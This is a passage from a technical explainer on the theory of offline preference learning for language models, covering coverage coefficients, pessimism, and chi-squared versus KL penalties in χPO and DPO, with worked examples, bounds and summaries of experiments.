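$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

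If π* belongs to Π, the middle part is at most 0, because no policy in Π scores higher than π̂. The error-transfer inequality limits the other two parts, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}.$$

C(π̂) is unknown before training because it depends on which policy will score highest, so a bound that holds in advance has to replace it with the largest coefficient in Π. This gives an all-policy guarantee. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, the first term is only 0.05, but the second is 10 if the largest coefficient in Π is a million.

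The reason for this goes beyond the proof. The comparator does not depend on the labels, so r̂ may underrate or overrate it. The learned policy was selected using r̂, and policies that r̂ overrates are more likely to be selected. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives the same reason for the all-policy condition in the classical analyses: the data must cover every candidate to keep greedy updates from overestimating rewards outside the data.

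A single-policy guarantee depends on C* but not on any other policy's coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one might hope for such a guarantee because the learner has to find only one good policy, which does not require evaluating all the others accurately. The guarantee also covers the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the model that generated the data.

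### Pessimism

To get a single-policy guarantee, the learner can lower each policy's score by the largest error that the data allow. Let ε₀ be the root-mean-square error of r̂ under π_ref after subtracting the average error on each prompt. By the earlier bound on estimated gains, r̂ misjudges how much π improves on π_ref by at most ε₀√(C(π) − 1). The pessimistic learner therefore maximizes

$$L(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \varepsilon_0\sqrt{C(\pi) - 1}.$$

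Apart from a constant that is the same for every policy, L(π) never exceeds J(π) and falls short of it by at most 2ε₀√(C(π) − 1). Leaving out that constant, the policy with the highest L satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon_0\sqrt{C^* - 1}.$$

This bound no longer includes the coefficient of π̂. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves it for policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, with the best such policy as the comparator. For greedy learning, it proves the same bound with a larger number in place of C*. That number is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the lowest reference probability among the responses that some reward function in the class ranks first for that prompt.

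In the three-response example, the reward model scores A correctly at 1 but C at 3 instead of 0, and ε₀ is about 0.095. The greedy learner picks C. Always answering A has a pessimistic score of 0.92, because A is common in the data and so its deduction is small. Always answering C has a deduction of almost 3, which leaves a score of 0.003. The pessimistic learner therefore picks A, even though it uses the same reward model.

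This rule requires the reference policy's probabilities and an upper limit on ε₀. The limit is harder to obtain because it depends on how well the reward class can represent the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes that a worst-case value is always available but can be too crude to be useful.

### A penalty proportional to the coefficient

The square root is awkward for training, because it applies to an average over prompts. The cost of a response to one prompt then depends on what the policy does on all the others. A penalty proportional to C(π) avoids this, since C(π) is a plain average over prompts and responses. Let π̂ now maximize

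$$\hat J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\pi).$$

The regret has the same three parts as before. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on the penalized score, the middle part satisfies

$$\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^* - C(\hat\pi)\big).$$

Adding the two error terms gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \frac{\beta}{2}C^* + \left[\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \frac{\beta}{2}C(\hat\pi)\right].$$

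Everything that depends on the learned policy is inside the square brackets. Write s for √C(π̂) and complete the square:

$$\varepsilon s - \frac{\beta}{2}s^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(s - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\right)^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The possible error grows with the square root of the learned policy's coefficient, while the penalty grows with the coefficient itself. However badly the data cover π̂, the penalty cancels all but a fixed amount of the error, and so

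$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \frac{\beta C^*}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Huang and colleagues call the second term bias, because a large β limits the learner even when r̂ is right. They call the third term overoptimization error. The two are equal at β = ε/√C*, which gives the smallest possible total, 2ε√C*. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, the regret is at most 0.1, even if the class contains policies with coefficients in the millions.

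The next table applies the penalty to the three-response example, where the comparator is the policy that always answers A. ε is about 0.095 and C* is 1.67, so the bound is tightest at β = 0.073. The last column gives the bound above, except in the greedy row, which uses the greedy bound with C(π̂) = 1,000.

| β | A | B | C | Coefficient | Regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.12 |
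| 0.0073 | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% | 75.6 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.073 | 97.1% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.73 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

At the smallest positive β, the policy still answers C more than a quarter of the time. At the largest β, it almost never answers C, but it still sometimes answers B, which is worse than A according to the data. The regret stays well below the bound, partly because r̂ happens to be correct about A.

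With preference labels, the pairwise error ε_pair replaces ε. The derivation still works if we measure each policy's reward relative to the reference policy's, because the reference terms cancel in the regret.

### From DPO to χPO

A developer could fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning on the penalized score. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of this approach, but their main method, χPO, trains the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does.

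DPO relies on recovering every response's score, up to a constant for each prompt, from the policy that solves the KL-penalized problem. The penalty (β/2)C(π) does not quite allow this. Setting the derivative of the penalized score to zero gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} + \lambda(x)$$

for every response that the policy can give, where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If a response scores below λ(x), its probability is simply zero. In the table's third row λ is 0.88, and B has probability zero. The policy would be the same if B scored 0.5 or −100 instead of 0, so nobody could recover B's score from the policy.

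Adding a KL penalty with the same weight β solves the problem. The derivative of the KL term contains the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which goes to minus infinity as the ratio goes to zero. It therefore always pays to give a response at least a little probability. The formula becomes

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

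and it holds for every response. (This Z(x) is an additive constant, unlike the normalizer in the DPO formula.) In the example, with β = 0.073, the added KL term lowers the probability of C from 2.9% to 2.6% and raises that of B from zero to about four in a million. The KL term's weight hardly matters. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee keeps the same form if one multiplies the weight by any positive number up to 1.

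Training then follows DPO with one function changed. Where DPO uses log z, χPO uses the link function φ(z) = z + log z:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^+|x_i)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^-|x_i)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R. The two link functions, log z and φ, nearly agree for responses that have become much rarer. At a ratio of 0.01, both are about −4.6. At a ratio of 100, log z is 4.6 and φ is 104.6, so a response needs a far higher score under χPO than under the log link before the policy produces it 100 times as often.

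This bounds the likelihood ratio from above. Suppose scores lie between 0 and R. For each prompt, the ratios average 1 under π_ref, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and φ is at most 1 for that response. Scores differ by at most R, so φ is at most 1 + R/β for every response. Since φ(z) is at least z when z is above 1, no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. C(π) is therefore also at most 1 + R/β, which is 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

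### Why the learned policy is pessimistic

χPO's training objective contains no explicit penalty and no separate maximization over policies, so it is not obvious that the regret derivation applies. Huang and colleagues connect the two through the implicit reward of the learned policy, which they define as

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right).$$

They prove that π̂ maximizes

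$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

where 𝔼_π averages over prompts and over responses from π. The proof is short. For each response, the derivative of this objective with respect to π(y|x) is proportional to r̂(x, y) − βφ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). By the definition of r̂, it is zero when π = π̂. The objective is concave, so a point where all these derivatives vanish is a global maximum.

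The statement is true of any policy that gives every response positive probability, trained or not. Training makes the implicit reward accurate. Choosing π̂ by maximum likelihood is the same as fitting r̂ to the labels, so ε_pair is small when n is large. The regret derivation needs both facts, that π̂ maximizes a penalized reward and that this reward is nearly right on the data. Since (β/2)χ² equals (β/2)C(π) minus a constant, the penalty is also the one in the derivation, apart from the KL term. Because π̂ is the best of all policies under its own implicit reward, the comparator does not have to belong to Π.

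### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_ref. It also makes two assumptions about Π, the class of policies that training can reach.

Realizability requires Π to contain the policy that maximizes the true reward minus the two penalties. This policy depends on β, so a class that meets the condition for one β may fail it for another. The other assumption, bounded implicit rewards, requires that for every policy in Π, the implicit scores of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V, where V is at least R. Both assumptions hold if Π consists of the solutions to this maximization problem for a set of reward functions that includes the true one, all with values between 0 and R, and V is then at most 2R.

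Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies the following bound against every comparator at once:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta C^* + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The symbol ≲ hides constant factors, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The three terms match those of the simple derivation, with ε of order $Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. The best β for a given comparator again leaves only the first term. To reach a regret of g, it is therefore enough to have

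$$n \approx \frac{C^*\log|\Pi|}{g^2}$$

comparisons, times factors that depend on V, R and δ. (Papers usually write ε for this target as well.) Doubling the comparator's coefficient doubles the number of comparisons, and halving the target quadruples it.

The exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model. To distinguish a reward gap of 0 from a gap of 1, the learner has to tell a 50% chance of winning from 73%. For gaps of 4 and 5, it has to tell 98.2% from 99.3%, so the same error in the reward barely changes the labels. The log |Π| factor appears because a larger class takes more comparisons to search. Real classes are infinite, so theorists replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate the class closely. For linear rewards with d features, log |Π| becomes roughly d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

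The assumption about V implies that no policy in Π has a ratio above 1 + V/β, so the class has all-policy coverage by construction. The policy that realizability requires has no ratio above 1 + R/β, so removing policies with much larger ratios keeps it in the class. But all-policy coverage alone would not give the theorem. Substituting 1 + V/β for the learned policy's coefficient in the greedy argument, and adding the bias βC*/2, gives a regret that shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ at the best β, which is slower than the theorem's $n^{-1/2}$.

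The two-step method, which fits an explicit reward model first, replaces V with R. Huang and colleagues prove this for a penalty that caps very large ratios. The method also needs a second sample of prompts, without responses or labels. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of those prompts. Unlabelled prompts are easy to collect, so a large sample can usually make this term small.

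### What the bound says in numbers

An appendix gives the theorem with explicit constants. For the equal mix of penalties that χPO uses, and β chosen for the comparator, the bound is

$$68\,V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With R = 1, V = 2, C* = 10, log(|Π|/δ) = 100 and a million comparisons, the bound is about 32. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a regret above 1, and the bound is uninformative. It falls to 1 at about a billion comparisons and to 0.1 at about 100 billion. Even these inputs are optimistic, because counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters gives a log |Π| of 11 billion instead of 100. The theorem is useful for understanding how the requirement scales with C*, n and the target, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

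The constants are not reliable. With the same inputs, the last line of the proof gives 26, and the general bound at the recommended β gives 45. The proof also contains a small error in the step that absorbs the KL term, which bounds the KL divergence by half the chi-squared divergence. This bound fails for a policy that always gives one response when the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability. The KL divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, while half the chi-squared divergence is 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which proves a single-policy guarantee for a chi-squared variant of DPO that also uses ratings, states the same inequality. Replacing it with the correct upper bound on the KL divergence, C(π) − 1, fixes the proof and only increases the constant in front of βC*.

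### Choosing β

The best value, β = ε/√C*, depends on the comparator's coefficient. One would like to compete with the best policy that the data cover well, but nobody knows which policy that is, let alone its coefficient. A wrong guess is not a disaster. If β is k times the ideal value, the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}\left(1 + \frac{k + 1/k}{2}\right).$$

It is therefore about three times as large when β is too large or too small by a factor of 10, as in the table for the three-response example. An error of that size in β corresponds to a guess for C* that is off by a factor of 100.

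With no guess at all, one can choose β without reference to C*. Setting β = ε turns the bound into ε(1 + √C*)²/2.

| C* | Bound with β = ε/√C* | Bound with β = ε | Extra data needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2ε | 2ε | none |
| 10 | 6.3ε | 8.7ε | 1.9 times as much |
| 100 | 20ε | 60.5ε | 9 times as much |
| 10,000 | 200ε | 5,100ε | 650 times as much |

The last column follows because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. When the coefficient is large, the universal choice makes regret proportional to C* instead of √C*, and the number of comparisons needed proportional to the square of C*. It increases both only slightly for comparators close to the reference policy, but greatly for distant ones.

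The universal choice still gives a useful guarantee, because one learned policy satisfies the bound against every comparator. Suppose ε = β = 0.01. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5, a second policy has a reward of 0.8 and a coefficient of 9, and a third has a reward of 1 and a coefficient of 100. Subtracting the bound from each reward gives 0.48, 0.72 and 0.40. The learned policy therefore earns at least 0.72, the largest of these values, and the user doesn't have to know which comparator gives it.

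Huang and colleagues show that a single β achieves the better rate, with √C*, against all comparators at once, if the policies come from a class of reward functions that includes the true one. This β makes the highest of these guaranteed rewards as high as possible. Computing it requires the true expected reward and the coefficient of every policy, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

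The square-root penalty avoids the problem in principle. At its maximum, it acts like the proportional penalty with β = ε₀/√(C(π̂) − 1), so the learned policy's coefficient sets the strength. But the learner still needs both ε₀ and the policy's coefficient over all prompts, and the latter does not appear in a loss that sums over individual pairs.

### Ratings, private labels and corrupted labels

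So far, ε has stood for everything that depends on the labels. Other kinds of data change ε but not the role of C*.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* studies numerical ratings for several responses to each prompt. One can fit a reward model to the ratings themselves or to the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. If some prompts get high ratings whatever the response, and the reward class cannot represent this effect, the error bound for fitting the ratings directly includes a term that more data cannot remove. Taking differences cancels the prompt's effect, as preference labels do. For a finite class of reward functions, the squared error from fitting differences has one part that shrinks as the total number of ratings grows and another that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Collecting more responses to the same prompts therefore reduces only the first part.

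Direct fitting can do better than fitting differences when the reward class is correct and the data rarely contain responses of clearly different quality to the same prompt, because it also uses the ratings' absolute level. The paper compared the two methods on 800 training prompts, with responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and ratings from each of three reward models in turn. Fitting differences gave lower regret for all three reward models once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by between 9.7% and 24.0%.

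Preference labels can also reveal information about the people who gave them, so software can protect labellers by flipping each label with a known probability f before storing it. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps χPO's link function but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, after rescaling the labels to undo the average effect of the flips. Its regret bound still grows with √C*, and the flips multiply the statistical part of the bound by 1/(1 − 2f). When f is 25%, that part doubles and the learner needs four times as many comparisons to offset the flips. When f is 40%, it needs 25 times as many. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) keeps the logarithmic loss for private labels and also obtains a single-policy guarantee, which it attributes to the chi-squared penalty.

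The squared loss also has an advantage when some labels are corrupt, because a single label can add at most 1 to it, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad source, Zhou and colleagues obtain an extra term in their error bound proportional to √(αC*). Corruption is therefore more harmful when the data cover the comparator poorly, and increasing n does not reduce this term.

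If the corruption happens after the privacy flips rather than before them, the extra term grows by a factor of √(1/(1 − 2f)), or 1.41 when f is 25%. This is because rescaling magnifies the corrupt labels along with the rest, and flips that come after the corruption dilute it first. These are only upper bounds, but Zhou and colleagues expect the difference to be real because a similar gap is provably tight in the simpler problem of estimating a mean.

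## What happens when training penalizes KL divergence instead?

The likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) grows exponentially with a response's score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty. A KL penalty therefore lets training move more probability to a rare response that the reward model overrates.

### How large the likelihood ratio can get

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and R. The KL-penalized solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and divides by Z(x), the average of these factors under π_ref. Both the factor and the average lie between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, so

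$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

χPO's combined penalty has the same lower limit, but its upper limit is 1 + R/β. That upper limit also holds for half chi-squared alone. For R = 1, the upper limits are as follows.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

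A response's ratio comes close to the KL limit if the response is extremely rare under π_ref and scores R while every other response scores 0. Common responses never get near the limit, because a response with reference probability p cannot have a ratio above 1/p.

Huang and colleagues also compare how the ratio in each solution depends on a response's score. Let u be the score minus the method's constant for that prompt, divided by β. In the KL solution, the ratio is $e^u$. In χPO, it is between u/2 and u when u is at least 1, and within a constant factor of $e^u$ when u is smaller.

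The choice of penalty hardly matters if all the ratios stay near 1. For example, when half of the reference model's responses become 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, the KL divergence is 0.00501 and half chi-squared is 0.00500. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also finds that, for choices between two responses, the two divergences differ little unless the policy can move far from π_ref.

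A KL penalty can also keep the ratio small, but it needs a much larger β. To keep every ratio below 1,000 when R = 1, β must be at least 0.145 under KL and only about 0.001 under chi-squared. A large β keeps the policy near π_ref even where the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues explain that DPO's bias is too large unless β shrinks like a power of 1/n, but at such a β the limit $e^{R/\beta}$ is too large to give a useful guarantee.

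The chi-squared penalty also limits improvement when the reward model correctly gives a rare response a high score. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the reward model scores correct solutions well above incorrect ones. With β = 0.01, a chi-squared penalty lets the trained policy solve the problem at most about 100 times in a million, while a KL penalty with the same β lets it do so almost every time.

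### A bad response that the data never show

Huang and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four responses, including the two rare ones mentioned earlier, one excellent and one bad. The learner knows that one of two reward functions is true. The functions differ only in which rare response is good, and here the learner has fitted the wrong one.

| Response | Reference probability | At n = 100 | True reward | Fitted reward |
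|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare good | 1/(2n) | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare bad | 1/(2n) | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common bad | (n−2)/(2n) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2, while a policy that always gives one of the rare responses has a coefficient of 2n. If the dataset contains neither rare response, both reward functions fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may return either one. A learner may still be able to match the safe response, which appears in about half of the draws.

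DPO fails to do so at β = 1/(2 ln n), which is 0.109 for n = 100. At that value, $e^{1/(2\beta)} = n$ and $e^{1/\beta} = n^2$. Before normalization, the safe response and the rare bad response have the weights

$$\tfrac12\cdot n = \tfrac n2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2n}\cdot n^2 = \tfrac n2.$$

The other two responses together weigh less than one half. DPO therefore gives the safe response and the rare bad response about 50% each. Its true expected reward and its regret against the safe response are both close to 1/4, however large n is. For any smaller β, the rare bad response dominates.

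With half chi-squared and β = 1/√n = 0.1, the ratio is (r̂ − λ)/β wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. The probabilities add up to one when

$$0.5\cdot\frac{0.5-\lambda}{0.1} + 0.005\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{0.1} = 1,$$

which gives λ = 0.307. The safe response then has a ratio of 1.93 and the rare bad one a ratio of 6.93. The next table also includes χPO's combined penalty and the β at which DPO does best in this example.

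| Penalty | β | Safe | Rare bad | Coefficient | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | 0.109 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0 | 0.251 |
| KL (DPO), best β | 0.219 | 83.4% | 8.2% | 2.7 | 0.082 |
| Half chi-squared | 0.1 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 2.1 | 0.017 |
| Half chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | 0.1 | 93.4% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 0.033 |

χPO has a slightly higher regret than half chi-squared alone because its KL term keeps some probability on the common bad response.

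The example concerns the worst case, not the average. If the tie between the two reward functions breaks the other way, DPO at β = 0.109 puts half of its probability on the rare good response and beats the safe response by 0.246. If both outcomes are equally likely, DPO's expected reward is 0.498, against exactly 0.5 for half chi-squared, so the chi-squared penalty mainly reduces risk here. In a real model, the two kinds of error are unlikely to balance this closely, because training searches a vast number of responses for high scores and only a small fraction of possible strings are good responses.

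Huang and colleagues also connect the example to a puzzling observation about DPO, which often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. The dataset here contains only the safe response and the common bad one. At β = 0.109, DPO lowers the safe response from 50% to 49.8% and the common bad one from 49% to 0.5%, and the probability they lose goes to a response outside the data. The half chi-squared penalty raises the safe response to 96.5%.

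### Why a larger β does not rescue DPO

With a single prompt, a larger β helps DPO. At β = 1/ln n, its regret is about 1/√n, the same rate as χPO's guarantee. Proposition A.1 of Huang and colleagues rules out this fix by adding a second prompt on which a large β increases regret.

The reference probabilities on the new prompt are the same, and both reward functions agree about it. The safe response has a small reward of ζ = ln 2/(2 ln n), and every other response has a reward of 0. A KL-penalized policy gives the safe response with probability

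$$\frac{e^{\zeta/\beta}}{1+e^{\zeta/\beta}}.$$

If β is at least 1/(2 ln n), then ζ/β is at most ln 2 and this probability is at most 2/3. The policy then loses at least ζ/3 on the new prompt, or at least ζ/6 on average if the two prompts are equally common. If β is smaller, the policy favors the rare bad response on the original prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at least 1/16 for small β and at least ln 2/(16 ln n) for large β. Halving the second bound requires squaring the number of comparisons.

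| n | KL, best β | Regret | Half chi-squared, β = 1/√n | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.215 | 0.057 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.00065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069 | 0.0057 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |

These figures assume that the dataset contains neither rare response and that the learner settles on the wrong reward function. As n grows, the rare responses become rarer and ζ shrinks, so the rows are not a learning curve for one fixed task.

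The proposition gives such a dataset a probability of at least 0.06. Its proof counts n draws, but n pairs contain 2n responses. The correct probability of missing both rare responses is $(1-1/n)^{2n}$, which is at least 1/16 for every $n \ge 2$, so the 0.06 bound still holds.

Several methods from 2024 try to make DPO pessimistic by adding a supervised loss, but this does not break the tie between the two candidate policies. The supervised loss favours policies that give high probability to the reference model's responses. The candidates differ only by swapping the rare responses, and π_ref gives those responses equal probability, so the loss is the same for both candidates, whatever its weight.

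This part of the result depends on the learner choosing between only two reward functions. Suppose the class also contained their average, which scores both rare responses at 1/2, the same as the safe one. The average fits the data equally well and has a lower supervised loss. In the one-prompt example with n = 100 and β = 0.109, DPO with the supervised loss would have a regret of only 0.005. Earlier proofs of single-policy guarantees for this method assume a convex class, meaning one that contains the averages of its members. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. Their counterexample shows that the general guarantee fails without convexity, but not how often it fails with real networks.

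### A summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The reference policy was Pythia-1B, a small open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on summaries. Training used about 93,000 labelled pairs. They then used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning data on 512 prompts. The table gives win percentages, with standard errors over three training runs.

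| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard DPO setting (first row), the two methods are indistinguishable. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses when β is 10 times smaller, while χPO's win rate stays near or above 48% throughout. In the two-pass run, DPO's win rate peaks after about half a pass and then falls. χPO also stays much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β.

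That last fact complicates the comparison, because the same β does not restrain both methods equally. A DPO user can choose a larger β or stop training early, and the best DPO result in the table is within the error of the best χPO result. The experiment is evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings better than DPO, but it gives little reason to expect χPO to do better when the settings are well chosen.

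It is also mostly a test of something weaker than a chi-squared penalty. Large likelihood ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced the link function z + log z with

$$z^{\alpha} + \gamma\log z,$$

and searched over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. Only α = 1 corresponds to chi-squared. Their list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2.00, values outside that search. The likeliest explanation is that the list records 1 + α, the order of the corresponding divergence. On that reading, only the χPO result for β = 0.05 and two passes, 56.1% against 50.3%, used chi-squared, and the other five used α = 1/4.

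The weaker link allows much larger ratios. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for chi-squared, and the same argument gives $21^4$, or about 194,000, for α = 1/4. KL allows far more, at 485 million. Huang and colleagues say that these intermediate penalties also have single-policy guarantees, but with regret that shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. The search over α and γ gave χPO four chances at each setting, which could explain a gap of a point or two but not the gap of 36 points or more at β = 0.005.

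### Rewards that stay wrong with more data

In the theory so far, the reward model is wrong because the data are limited. Laidlaw and colleagues study a proxy reward that may be wrong for any reason, including consistent bias in the labels. They assume only that it has a positive correlation κ with the true reward across the reference policy's responses.

Let g be the policy's gain over π_ref in true expected reward, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under π_ref. Let g̃ be the same quantity for the proxy. For a model that gives one response per prompt, their Theorem 5.1 becomes

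$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\big(C(\pi)-1\big)}\right).$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, then subtracting κ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − κ² under π_ref. By Cauchy-Schwarz, its mean under π is at most the square root in the formula. This mean equals g̃ − κg, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

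With κ = 0.8 and C(π) = 2, the deduction is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. No policy with that coefficient can raise the proxy by more than 1 standard deviation, so the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error below 10% of the true reward's variance implies a correlation of at least 0.9, so the correlation need not come from a separate study of the proxy.

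KL divergence cannot replace the coefficient in this theorem. Take the earlier policy that gives a response z 1% of the time when π_ref gives it with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Its KL divergence is 0.17 and its coefficient is about a million. Suppose the proxy gives z an average score and is right about everything else, but the true reward of z is 10,000 standard deviations below average. Because z is so rare, the correlation under π_ref is still 0.995. The policy's true expected reward nevertheless falls by about 100 standard deviations, almost exactly the largest loss that the theorem permits. The small KL divergence gives no warning. (If true rewards have a narrow range, a response given 1% of the time cannot do so much damage.)

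The theorem's lower bound does not always guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, yet the bound is never positive. These problems have several starting situations, and rewards vary partly for reasons the policy can't change. With a single prompt, slightly raising each likelihood ratio in proportion to the proxy reward gives a positive guarantee whenever the two rewards are positively correlated.

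Researchers tested the idea with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. Unlike DPO and χPO, their training method sampled fresh responses and scored them with the proxy. They ran five random seeds and report the best penalty strength for each divergence. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference model to produce the win rates.

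| Penalty | Median true reward | Standard deviation | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 | not reported | not reported |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

The reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Both penalties prevented the collapse in the typical run, and the medians were close. The main difference is that one KL run failed badly even at the best penalty strength.

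The way the penalties enter training makes this comparison harder to interpret. For a sampled response with likelihood ratio w, Laidlaw and colleagues add log w + 1/w − 1 to the loss for KL and w + 1/w − 2 for chi-squared. Averaged over responses from π, these terms equal the intended divergences, but their gradients are correct only if the code also accounts for how changing the policy changes which responses it samples. Without that correction, the average gradient of the first term is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which penalizes a policy for making the reference model's usual responses unlikely but hardly restrains large ratios on rare ones. The second term has the gradient of half chi-squared plus the same reversed divergence. The failed run may therefore be weak evidence about the ordinary KL penalty.

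The same paper includes four tasks without language models: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In these tasks, training can penalize changes in the probabilities of actions at each step, or changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. With the first kind of penalty, KL gave a higher median true reward than chi-squared in three of the four tasks. With the second, chi-squared did better in all four, though the margin was large only in the grid world. This fits the theory, because Theorem 5.1 covers only the second kind. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence between action probabilities gives such a guarantee in general, since a small change at one step can lead to very different situations later.

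### When another model generated the data

The argument for chi-squared over KL assumes that π_ref, the policy in the penalty, also generated the preference data. Barla and colleagues point out that this assumption is often false. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes responses from GPT-4.

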